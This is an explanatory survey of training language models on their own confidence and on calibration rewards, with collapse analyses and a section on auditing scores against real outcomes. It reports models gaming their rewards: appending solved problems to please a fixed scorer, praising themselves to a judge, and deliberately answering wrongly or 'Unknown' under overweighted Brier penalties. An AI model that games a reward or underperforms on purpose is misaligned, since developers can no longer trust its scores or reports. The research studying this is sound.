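| Probabilities of the two tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | −0.69 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.51 | −0.33 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.61 | −0.06 |
| 99.9% and 0.1% | 2.76 | −0.01 |

The entropy reward can't rise above zero, but self-certainty grows without limit as the model lowers the unused token's probability toward zero. Neither number is a probability of being right, so neither is strictly a confidence score.

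The third reward is based on a majority vote. The model answers each problem several times, and a response earns 1 if its final answer is the most common one and 0 otherwise.

Training then usually compares responses to the same problem by subtracting their average reward from each response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If five of eight responses agree, those five score +0.77 and the other three score −1.29. Training makes the five more likely and the three less likely. If all eight agree, every response scores zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

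### Intuitor's gains

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced Intuitor, the best-known method based on self-certainty, in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. They used different rewards to train copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 maths problems, then tested them on maths and programming.

| Reward in training | School maths | Competition maths | Writing code | Predicting a program's output |
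|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Intuitor did almost as well in maths as training on correct answers, and better in programming, which was not part of the training. Training on self-certainty had also made it more informative at that stage, since it separated right responses from wrong ones better than the self-certainty of the model trained on correct answers.

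Some of the gain probably came from learning to respond in the expected format. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 0.2% on school maths before training, because it produced repetitive nonsense when prompted in a chat format. Intuitor raised its score to 71.1%. A model is unlikely to learn that much arithmetic from its own confidence, so most of the ability must have been there already.

Intuitor uses self-certainty only to rank responses the model has already produced. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters directly to raise self-certainty. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

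In another comparison, a fixed copy of the original model scored the responses. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to its response, which raised its score. Responses became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the current version of the model did the scoring, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that an evolving scorer prevents this exploitation.

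That conclusion was too general. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while accuracy on separate maths problems fell from 73% to zero. This drop happened within a single pass through the training problems, so unusually long training wasn't the cause. In one late response, the model calculated that 284/2 = 142, then left 142 out of its list of divisors and repeatedly checked the incomplete list. That response had higher self-certainty than the one the model had given at its best stage.

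### Why confidence rewards sharpen existing preferences

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains both the early gains and their limit. It starts from the standard training objective, which is the expected reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The best model under this objective follows Gans's formula, with β in place of λ. With a majority vote, the reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for the rest, which multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(1/β).

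If β is 1, each full update multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. An answer with a 0.60 share has odds of 1.5. After one update the odds are 4.08, which is a share of 0.80. The next two updates raise the share to 0.92 and 0.97. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so a wrong favourite gains as quickly as a right one.

He et al. prove that the favourite answer's share converges to 1, provided that the favourite stays the same and every update increases its share. In practice, each update moves only part of the way, but in the same direction. He et al. extend the argument to the other confidence rewards, which also amplify what the model already prefers.

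Sharpening can still raise accuracy a lot. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time on every problem. That answer is right on 70% of problems, and on the rest the right answer comes up 20% of the time. A single response is then right 48% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2). Complete sharpening makes the model always give its most common answer, which raises accuracy to 70% without correcting that answer on any problem. The model's confidence in these answers rises from 60%, which was too low, to 100%, which is too high. On the other 30% of problems, the right answer no longer comes up.

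He et al. found the same effect when they trained a small model on 25 problems, one at a time, and rewarded it for confidence. In 22 cases the model became surer of the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

### Rise and fall

Accuracy in the example would level off at 70% if the model's favourite answers never changed, but in practice it falls. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, using a majority vote to set the reward. At first, this method matched or beat training on correct answers in three maths competitions. Accuracy then declined while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

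The researchers varied four training settings across five rewards. Nearly every combination eventually deteriorated, though the rewards failed in different ways. The most stable settings they found lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability of the whole response | Responses became too short |
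| Average token entropy | Responses became repetitive |
| Average log-probability of each token | Responses became repetitive |

The third failure is that rewarding a response's probability favors short responses. That probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so 100 tokens at 99% each give 0.37, while ten tokens at 95% each give 0.60. The short response gets a higher reward even though the model is less sure of every token in it. Averaging over tokens removes this advantage, but then the model can raise its average by repeating text, because repeated text is easy to predict.

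The timing of the collapse depends heavily on the model. With settings chosen to speed it up, seven models collapsed after between 14 and 195 steps. Those that lasted longer tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers, so He and colleagues suggest using the number of steps before collapse as a test of which model to train, one that takes little compute. They define collapse as the point where the accuracy of the rewards, measured against correct answers, drops below 1%, although they say the test requires no correct answers.

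### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

He and colleagues also trained on subsets of different sizes, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. This is surprising because more data usually makes training more reliable.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation. Some of a model's parameters mainly affect its answers to one problem, while others affect its answers to every problem, for example by making it favor short answers or a particular number. In 600 training steps, the model sees each problem 600 times if the set has 32 problems, but only about 38 times if it has 512, so what it learns about any one problem builds up more slowly in the larger set. A shared habit is rewarded at every step, whichever problems the model sees, so it grows just as fast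 in a large set as in a small one.

In Ding's simplest model, every problem has two possible answers, and the model's leaning on problem i is

z_i = u_i + λv.

Here u_i is specific to that problem, v is the shared habit, and λ is how strongly the habit affects each answer. If half the problems lean one way and half the other, their effects on v cancel out, but random variation soon upsets this balance. A small shared push then reinforces itself while the favoured answer's share is below about 79% on most problems, and dies away above that share.

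Training is therefore a race between settling individual problems and amplifying the habit. The habit wins when the number of problems exceeds roughly

ln(1/δ) / (λ²G),

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance and G is larger for less confident models. In simulations with λ = 0.1, the tipping point was about 536 problems. Below it, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%. Above it, the model gave the same answer to every problem, so the majority-vote reward was almost perfect and accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance. Doubling λ should reduce the tipping point to about a quarter.

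Ding then trained a small neural network to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. When Ding removed the shared direction from the network's design, no run collapsed, and putting it back restored the collapse. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network, but Ding did not test it on pretrained language models. Forecasts made from the network before training were right 71% of the time, no better than always predicting a collapse.

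A bonus for keeping the two answers balanced stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell. The network learned another pattern that was balanced but unrelated to the task.

### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, view majority voting more favourably, though they also find that shared errors are the dangerous ones. They compared the parameter changes produced by majority votes with those produced by correct answers. On five models, the two sets of changes pointed in almost the same direction once they allowed for sampling noise, even though many of the votes were wrong.

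They attribute this to how training combines problems. In a typical batch, less than 1% of the change in the model's response to a problem comes from that problem itself. Errors that point in different directions mostly cancel, leaving the direction the correct votes share. For one model, an update based on majority votes still made correct responses more likely on 82% of the problems where the vote was wrong.

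Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards preserved the direction of the update, but reversing the same proportion by a rule that targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones destroyed it. A reward with a low error rate can therefore still be unsafe if its errors reinforce the same habit.

The main comparison includes only problems on which the model gave both right and wrong responses, 164 out of 256 in one batch. Among the excluded problems, a majority vote can have an effect only where every response was wrong, because responses that are all right also all agree. Wilson and colleagues also found that training on correct answers produced a better model in the end, even though the updates at each step were similar.

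### Selective internal feedback

Lu and colleagues propose selective internal feedback to address a different weakness. A response's average self-certainty can be high because the model is extremely sure of some tokens, even if it is unsure of others. They therefore rank the tokens in each response from most to least certain and take ten windows of 100 tokens across the ranking. One response beats another if its certainty is higher in at least eight windows. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three-quarters of the other eligible responses to the same problem, and 0 otherwise. They exclude from training any response shorter than 550 tokens and any problem on which every eligible response earns the same reward.

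The table gives average accuracy on 12 maths and science tests. It uses the final version of each model trained with selective feedback, but for each of the other models it uses the version that did best on validation problems, which favours those models.

| Model | No training | Intuitor | Majority vote | Selective feedback | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
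| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

Selective feedback also kept more of its gains. From the middle to the end of one comparison, its accuracy on the training problems fell only from 75% to 71%, while Intuitor's fell from 69% to 25%. When training simply rewarded the two most confident responses to each problem, accuracy reached 76% and then fell to 6%, so the details of the voting seem to matter.

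However, accuracy was still falling at the end, and the full training run lasted only 115 steps. The reward is still based entirely on confidence, so a model that became more certain across all ten windows would get a higher reward without being right more often.

*SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the existing reward but changes how much each response counts, according to whether the model's internal activity while producing it fits the main patterns in its other responses to the same problem. Averaged over two models, accuracy in maths was 2.7 percentage points higher than with the strongest earlier methods that train without correct answers. A model can also have a consistent internal pattern for a wrong answer, so better accuracy after ordinary training doesn't show how the method would behave under much stronger optimisation pressure.

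### Where self-training works

The best-supported use is training on small sets of problems. He et al. trained on 32 problems with three random seeds, and none of the runs collapsed. In another test, they deliberately chose 32 problems on which almost every majority vote was wrong. Training reinforced the model's wrong answers on those problems, but the model still improved on two separate maths competitions.

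This makes the method suitable for test-time training, in which a developer adapts a model to the questions it is about to answer. Majority-vote training on the 40 problems of one competition improved the model's results on that competition and on a harder one, without a collapse. Ding's account suggests that this is because the model can settle on an answer to each problem before a shared habit develops.

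Training a model on its own confidence can also prepare it for training that rewards correct answers. Zhao and colleagues trained one model with Intuitor for one pass through the problems, then rewarded it for correct answers in a second pass. It scored 67.2% on competition maths, compared with 64.4% for a model rewarded for correct answers in both passes. Averaging the two rewards throughout training didn't help.

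Ma and colleagues combine confidence with a few worked solutions verified by experts. Their method measures whether each step of the model's reasoning makes its final answer more likely. If the steps add little support for the answer, training relies more on the verified solution and less on confidence. With few verified solutions, the method averaged 54.1% on three specialist tests and one general test, compared with 49.4% for Intuitor. With full supervision, it did about as well as training on correct answers.

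For longer training, He and colleagues favour rewards from external checks. A proof or program can be hard to write, but checking the proof or running the program takes little compute, and the check doesn't become less strict as the model becomes more confident. The check still has to cover what matters, which the visible tests in SpecBench did not.

In their own experiment, a model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and then judge whether its expression was correct. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own judgements, and their accuracy fell. The accuracy then recovered, while the number of correct solutions kept rising. The same model did the judging, so the check wasn't fully external, but checking a sum leaves much less room for error than rating one's own confidence. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for a model that had learned to get higher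 scores from a separate judge by praising itself. Part of the model's reward came from a rule-based check that the judge's biases couldn't affect.

### Has collapse been overcome or postponed?

A method that changes the model more slowly will usually collapse later, so a longer stable period is weak evidence that the method is better. Comparing methods after they have moved the model equally far from its starting point would be more informative. If one method's model is then clearly more accurate, that method has improved what training rewards, not just slowed training.

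The most convincing evidence would be a run on thousands of problems that continues until the reward stops rising, with accuracy on separate problems still close to its peak. With a majority vote, the reward stops rising and training ends once all the responses to each problem agree. Self-certainty can always go higher, so the run would have to continue far beyond the point where Intuitor fails. The most stable runs in He and colleagues' study collapsed after about 1,000 steps, so 115 steps is much too short.

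The result should also hold for models that start out uncertain, which Ding expects to collapse soonest, and for models much larger than those in these studies, which had at most 14 billion parameters. Researchers should report results for the final version of the model as well as the best one. As in Gans's example, the reward doesn't show when to stop training, so even a developer who trains entirely on confidence needs some problems with known answers to decide when to stop.

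## Rewarding language models for stating their confidence accurately

A developer who has the right answers to the training problems can use them to check a model's confidence as well as its answers. The model answers a question and states how likely it is to be right, and the reward depends on both the answer and the stated confidence. This training is meant to correct overconfidence, which more common training methods leave in place or make worse.

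### Why models overstate their confidence

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this stage tends to produce calibrated probabilities. Training penalises the model for giving too little probability to the text that comes next. If its high probabilities were all too high by the same proportion, lowering them would reduce the penalty, so training would lower them. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

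Those are probabilities inside the model. The confidence a model states in words can be badly wrong from the start. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions from HotpotQA, a reading test, and state its confidence. It got 40% right, and its stated confidence was off by an average of 53 percentage points.

Training only for correct answers doesn't correct overconfidence. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states, so the model isn't penalized for overstating it. When Damani and colleagues trained the model this way, its accuracy rose to 63%, but its confidence was still off by 37 points and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that claimed to be certain of every answer would produce the same figures. On six other tests, the average error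 in the model's confidence grew from 40 points to 46.

Training on human ratings can directly increase a model's confidence, because people often prefer answers that sound confident. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a reward model that learns to predict those ratings picks up the same preference, and training on its scores makes confident answers more common whether or not they are right. The effect on stated confidence is less clear. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study which found that, in models trained on human ratings, confidence stated in words was better calibrated than the models' internal probabilities.

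### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests used this grading, while the tenth gave partial credit.

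Suppose a careful model answers 80 of 100 questions, gets 70 right and says "I don't know" to the other 20. A second model gives the same 80 answers but guesses on the other 20 and gets four of those right. The second model scores higher, 74 points to 70, although it made 26 errors and the careful model made ten. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the later version of the paper, gives a real example. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini by answering almost everything, though it got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

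Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and zero for "I don't know". If p is the chance of being right, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. This is the same calculation as the company's payment threshold, where a $90 loss and a $10 gain gave a bar of 0.9. With a penalty of 3, the careful model in the example scores 40 and the guesser scores −4.

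Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some school examinations have used. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty. They call this an open rubric. It lets the same model guess on a lenient test and decline to answer when unsure on a strict one. If the penalty is hidden, a model that suits the lenient test will do badly on the strict one.

They tried this on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers each question twice and declines to answer if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer chasing a high score would leave it out. Under open rubrics it raised the score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

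The models declined to answer more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Kalai and colleagues report that, without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

The incentive is real, but it is unclear how much overconfidence it explains. The experiment compares scores for existing models, so it doesn't show that a developer who trained or selected models under open rubrics would get fewer confident errors. A threshold also reveals only whether the model's confidence is above or below it, so a company that needs to know whether a job has a 70% or a 95% chance of success has to ask the model for a number.

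### How a calibration reward can go wrong

A language model rewarded with the Brier score gets the best expected score by reporting its confidence honestly. But training on the Brier score alone also favours deliberately wrong answers, because it rewards only the accuracy of the confidence, not the quality of the answer. A model that gives an answer it can tell is wrong and reports zero confidence scores 0, which is the best possible score. A model that tries its best, has a 70% chance of being right and honestly reports 70% has an expected score of −0.21.

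Adding one point for a right answer solves the problem. The honest attempt is now worth 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49, while the deliberate failure is still worth 0. The size of the Brier penalty matters, however. If the developer multiplies it by a weight k, an honest model's expected reward is

p − kp(1 − p) = p × (1 − k(1 − p)).

| Chance of being right | Brier penalty alone | One point for a right answer, k = 1 | One point for a right answer, k = 2 |
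|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (wrong on purpose) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

At k = 2, a model gets a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of being right, p, is below one half. At k = 4, the cutoff is three-quarters. If k is 1 or less, the expected reward always rises with p, so failing on purpose never increases it. A developer who cares a lot about calibration might choose a large k, and would then be rewarding the model for giving up on hard questions.

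### A combined reward for answers and confidence

Damani and colleagues use k = 1 and prove that the resulting reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states that answer's true chance of being right. The same holds for other proper scoring rules if the penalty is bounded and the point for correctness is large enough. The result does not hold for the logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, because its penalty for a confident error has no limit.

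The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with several paragraphs of text. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two-thirds of the questions, so low confidence was often appropriate. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, discussed how uncertain that answer was and stated its confidence. To calculate the calibration error in the table, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The new tasks are six tests on other subjects.

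| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Accuracy on new tasks | Calibration error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correct answers, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

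The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Given one right answer and one wrong one, a model trained with it was more confident in the right one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% (chance) after training only for correct answers.

Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the extra reflection. When the researchers asked the model trained only for correct answers to discuss its uncertainty first, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained on the combined reward to skip that discussion, its error was still just 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

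The results in maths were less impressive. The combined reward cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, but a second model trained to judge the answers did equally well on that measure and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (78% against 67%). Using one model for both jobs still takes less compute than using two.

*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same combined reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

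### Three conditions for a safe reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call deliberate failure of this kind "confidence reward hacking" and work out which rewards prevent it. They consider any reward that pays f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence, and set three conditions:

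- **Interpretability:** f rises with c and g falls, so confidence earns more on right answers and costs more on wrong ones.
- **Proper scoring:** stating the true chance of being right gives the highest expected reward.
- **Best effort:** for a model that reports honestly, a better chance of being right always means a higher expected reward.

Proper scoring guarantees interpretability, so a developer only has to check for proper scoring and best effort. The Brier score alone fails the best-effort check, as does the combined reward when k is above 1.

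Tan and colleagues also show that these rewards are closely related to Kalai's penalty. Suppose a grader draws the threshold t at random and the model answers only if its stated confidence is above t. If the model understates its confidence, it skips questions it should answer, and if it overstates its confidence, it answers when the penalty is too high. It therefore gets the best average score by reporting its actual confidence. If the probability of drawing a threshold t is proportional to 1 − t, the average score is exactly Damani and colleagues' combined reward. At a stated confidence of 70%, for example, a right answer scores 0.91 and a wrong one scores −0.49 by either calculation.

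### Where models gave up on purpose

Tan and colleagues trained three small models (Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B) with rewards that met the conditions and rewards that did not. They used two sets of maths problems, BigMath and the harder DeepMath-103K, as well as HotpotQA and a version of it with some source paragraphs removed. They trained only Qwen 2.5 on all four datasets. The table gives its accuracy on questions of medium difficulty, except for HotpotQA, whose test questions are all rated hard.

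| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath-103K | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 75.5% | 39.4% | 42.5% | 65.7% |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Combined, k = 1 | 74.8% | 38.0% | 41.8% | 65.0% |
| Combined, k = 2 | 75.2% | 0% | 23.2% | 65.1% |

The model trained on the Brier score alone stopped giving right answers. With k = 2, the model gave up on every question in DeepMath-103K, including easy problems that it could otherwise solve about half the time. On the altered HotpotQA, it gave up more on harder questions. Accuracy was 16% lower on easy questions, 45% lower on medium ones and 54% lower on hard ones than with training only for correct answers. Some of its final responses were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

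The incentive doesn't always take effect. Setting k = 2 made almost no difference on the hard BigMath problems, where the model was right only about a third of the time. Tan and colleagues leave the reason for future work. The other two models also lost accuracy on the altered HotpotQA with k = 2, which suggests the problem isn't limited to Qwen 2.5.

A developer who checked only calibration would have preferred the models that gave wrong answers on purpose, because it is easy to be well calibrated about such answers. On the altered HotpotQA, Qwen 2.5 had a calibration error of 0.04 and a Brier penalty of 0.12 with k = 2, compared with 0.06 and 0.20 with k = 1. But its overall accuracy was 29% with k = 2 and 42% with k = 1. This is a Goodhart effect on the measure of calibration itself, and reporting accuracy alongside calibration is enough to expose it.

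Declining to answer hard questions is sometimes the right behaviour, and Kalai and colleagues' penalty is meant to produce it. But k = 2 sets a threshold of one half that the developer did not choose, and it makes refusals hard to distinguish from wrong answers.

### Rewards that lean towards overconfidence or caution

Rewards that meet all three conditions can still penalise overconfidence and underconfidence differently. The Brier score penalises them equally, so if the true chance is 70%, reporting either 90% or 50% lowers the expected reward by 0.04. Under a reward that Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid, which corresponds to drawing every threshold with equal probability, reporting 90% lowers it by 0.13 and reporting 50% lowers it by 0.05. Other rewards penalise underconfidence more. Training only for correct answers is the extreme case of favouring overconfidence, because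 it doesn't penalise miscalibration at all.

This matters when training is imperfect and the model can't learn its exact chance of success. The next table shows how far Qwen 2.5's average confidence exceeded its accuracy under each reward, ordered from the reward that made it most overconfident to the one that made it most cautious.

| Reward | HotpotQA | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed |
|---|---|---|
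| Correct answers only | 33 points | 55 points |
| Strong lean towards overconfidence | 33 points | 23 points |
| Combined, k = 1 | 12 points | 6 points |
| Lean towards caution | 11 points | 6 points |
| Brier-log hybrid | 11 points | 5 points |

The order mostly holds, but the last three differ only slightly, and even the most cautious reward left the model overconfident. Caution can also lower accuracy. On medium DeepMath-103K problems, the hybrid reduced it from 39% to 23%, although the hybrid meets all the conditions and gives the model no incentive to fail on purpose. For a company that loses $90 on a bad job and gains $10 on a good one, leaning towards caution makes sense in principle, but the company would need to check how much less work would get finished.

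### New tasks and rewards for high confidence

All of these rewards need a known right answer for every training problem, and they need each of the model's answers to be simply right or wrong. Merging customer lists doesn't fit this well, because a merged file can be mostly free of duplicates. Tan and colleagues also warn that mistakes in marking the answers can carry over into the model's confidence.

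Calibration carries over only partly to new tasks. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.03 on the kind of question it had trained on and 0.21 on new tasks. Training only for correct answers gave a much worse error of 0.46 on the new tasks, but Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining error is often high. Their model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers to a new task that couldn't all be right. An extra round of preparation before the maths training reduced the error on new tasks from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those tasks fell to 44%, below the untrained model's 48%. Tan and colleagues' main results come from testing each model on the same kind of question it had trained on, so they provide little evidence about calibration on new tasks.

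The proofs also assume that the model gains nothing from high confidence apart from the reward for accuracy. If high confidence also wins approval, the model has an incentive to exaggerate it, as Lovén and colleagues described. The point for correctness doesn't prevent this, because a correct answer earns the same point whatever confidence the model states. A developer could therefore train a model to report its confidence honestly and then undo that training by later rewarding it for getting jobs approved.

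## Testing a score against what was delivered

Anyone who relies on a score has to keep comparing it with results, but ordinary monitoring rarely does this. A dashboard typically shows how many cases pass and what they score. In the earlier example of 700 paid jobs, both figures looked good while the delivery rate fell from 92% to 70%.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Lenders and courts see outcomes only for the people they approve or release. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. A risk score predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime before trial. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, the court never learns what that person would have done. Judges may also notice things the records leave out. If a judge releases only the most reassuring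 of the defendants with a given score, their good results make everyone with that score look safe. D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for testing a new system therefore come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

A lender can measure the problem by approving some loans at random. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) studied a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applicants at random. Of those borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 whom the company had accepted in the usual way. Selection can't explain the whole difference. Even if all 18,047 applicants the company rejected would have defaulted, the default rate for accepted and rejected applicants combined would have been only 58%. The random sample must have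 differed in some other way too, perhaps in its timing.

Lenders without a random sample often use reject inference, which means guessing whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The crudest version counts them all as defaulters. Another sorts them by score and assumes they would have defaulted somewhat more often than accepted applicants with similar scores. The lender's own data can't show whether either guess is right. In simulations, a version by Kozodoi and colleagues recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost by training only on accepted applicants.

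They had more success estimating how well an existing model would perform. In the simulations, testing on accepted applicants gave an estimated default rate of about 1.4% among the borrowers a model picked, when the true rate was about 21%. Filling in the missing outcomes many times, with probabilities taken from an existing score, roughly halved the typical error. This is useful, but the test itself still relies on a score.

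Outcomes also arrive late. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller et al., 2018) uses credit data that count a borrower as defaulting if a payment is 90 days overdue at any time in the next 18 to 24 months. A lender that makes 1,000 loans a month could make 24,000 before it has full results for the first 1,000. Missed payments in the first few months give an earlier warning, but they are another proxy.

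### How many cases to audit

An audit checks the true outcome for cases drawn at random, whatever their score. Auditing finished work is straightforward, because the company can open a merged file whether or not it passed. To audit its scores, a lender has to make some loans it would normally refuse, which is expensive when two-thirds of them go bad.

Lovén and colleagues give a bound on the number of audits needed. Suppose a score claims a success rate of 92%, and the company wants to know whether the true rate is lower by a gap d. It audits K jobs and raises an alarm if the success rate among them is below the midpoint between the two rates. The chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing the gap are each at most 5% if

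K = 2 ln(1/0.05) / d².

| Gap between claimed and true success | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 22 percentage points | 124 |
| 10 points | 600 |
| 5 points | about 2,400 |
| 2 points | about 15,000 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many audits. The total number of jobs hardly matters, so 124 random audits are enough to detect a 22-point gap whether there are 700 jobs or 70,000.

The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to differ from its true value. It assumes that the company draws jobs at random, that the true rate stays the same during the audit, that each check gives the right answer, and that the results are independent. If 124 jobs come from ten providers, each of which does all its work well or all of it badly, the audit contains only about ten independent results.

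When these assumptions hold, the bound is cautious because it covers every possible success rate. The company can tell a 92% success rate from a 70% one with 33 audits if it raises the alarm at six or more bad jobs. The chance of each kind of error is about 4%. About 400 audits are enough to tell 92% from 87%.

An audit of this size tests only the average. It would not expose an agent that reports the same confidence for every job, and it can easily miss rare failures. If ten of 3,000 passing files are empty, 124 random audits have only a 34% chance of including any of them. A company that wants to test individual providers or ranges of scores needs a separate sample for each.

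### A check that uses different evidence

Counting the duplicates in a file takes time, so a company may prefer an automatic test based on signs of quality. If those signs also determine the score, the test will be wrong whenever the score is. In *Better Call Reward*, for example, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended only on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the response. On 320 separate questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the share of responses with a clear yes or no fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

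Sahoo and Shenk had designed a diagnostic to catch this kind of failure. It scored how lawyerly a response looked, from 0 to 1, using the same three features as the reward, but in practice it depended almost entirely on length. The scores varied widely before training. Afterwards nearly all of them were close to 1, so the diagnostic could not separate right answers from wrong ones. The average rose from 0.84 to 0.98, which might have alerted somebody to a change in style but would not have shown that most of the right answers had disappeared.

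Another of their checks tested whether citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names it found in one set of responses passed, although only a search of a case database could show whether the cases exist. The failure did show up in two simpler measures, accuracy on questions with known answers and the share of responses that contained an answer.

The study used one model and one training run, and its limit on response length may have caused much of the collapse. The reward encouraged responses longer than the limit, and the answer was supposed to come last, so the limit may have cut the answer off. Whether or not the limit caused the collapse, the diagnostic had the same weakness as the reward.

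Adding a second evaluator can fail for the same reason. Suppose one evaluator passes 10% of bad jobs. A second with the same error rate would reduce that to 1% if its mistakes were independent, but if both rely on the agent's report, they could pass the same 10%. Separating the roles of acting and assessing doesn't solve this. For the merged lists, the audit has to examine the file rather than the report.

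### Human reviewers

Having a person approve each case is a common safeguard, but people can come to rely on the system they are checking. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Mark Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study of 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with help from an AI system. The researchers lowered the system's reliability in steps from 90% to zero, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to 58%. Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked.

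Asking physicians to form their own view before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last stage, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so abruptly. The physicians were also right more often than not when the AI was always wrong, so they did much more than approve its answers. The more worrying result is that few reported the decline.

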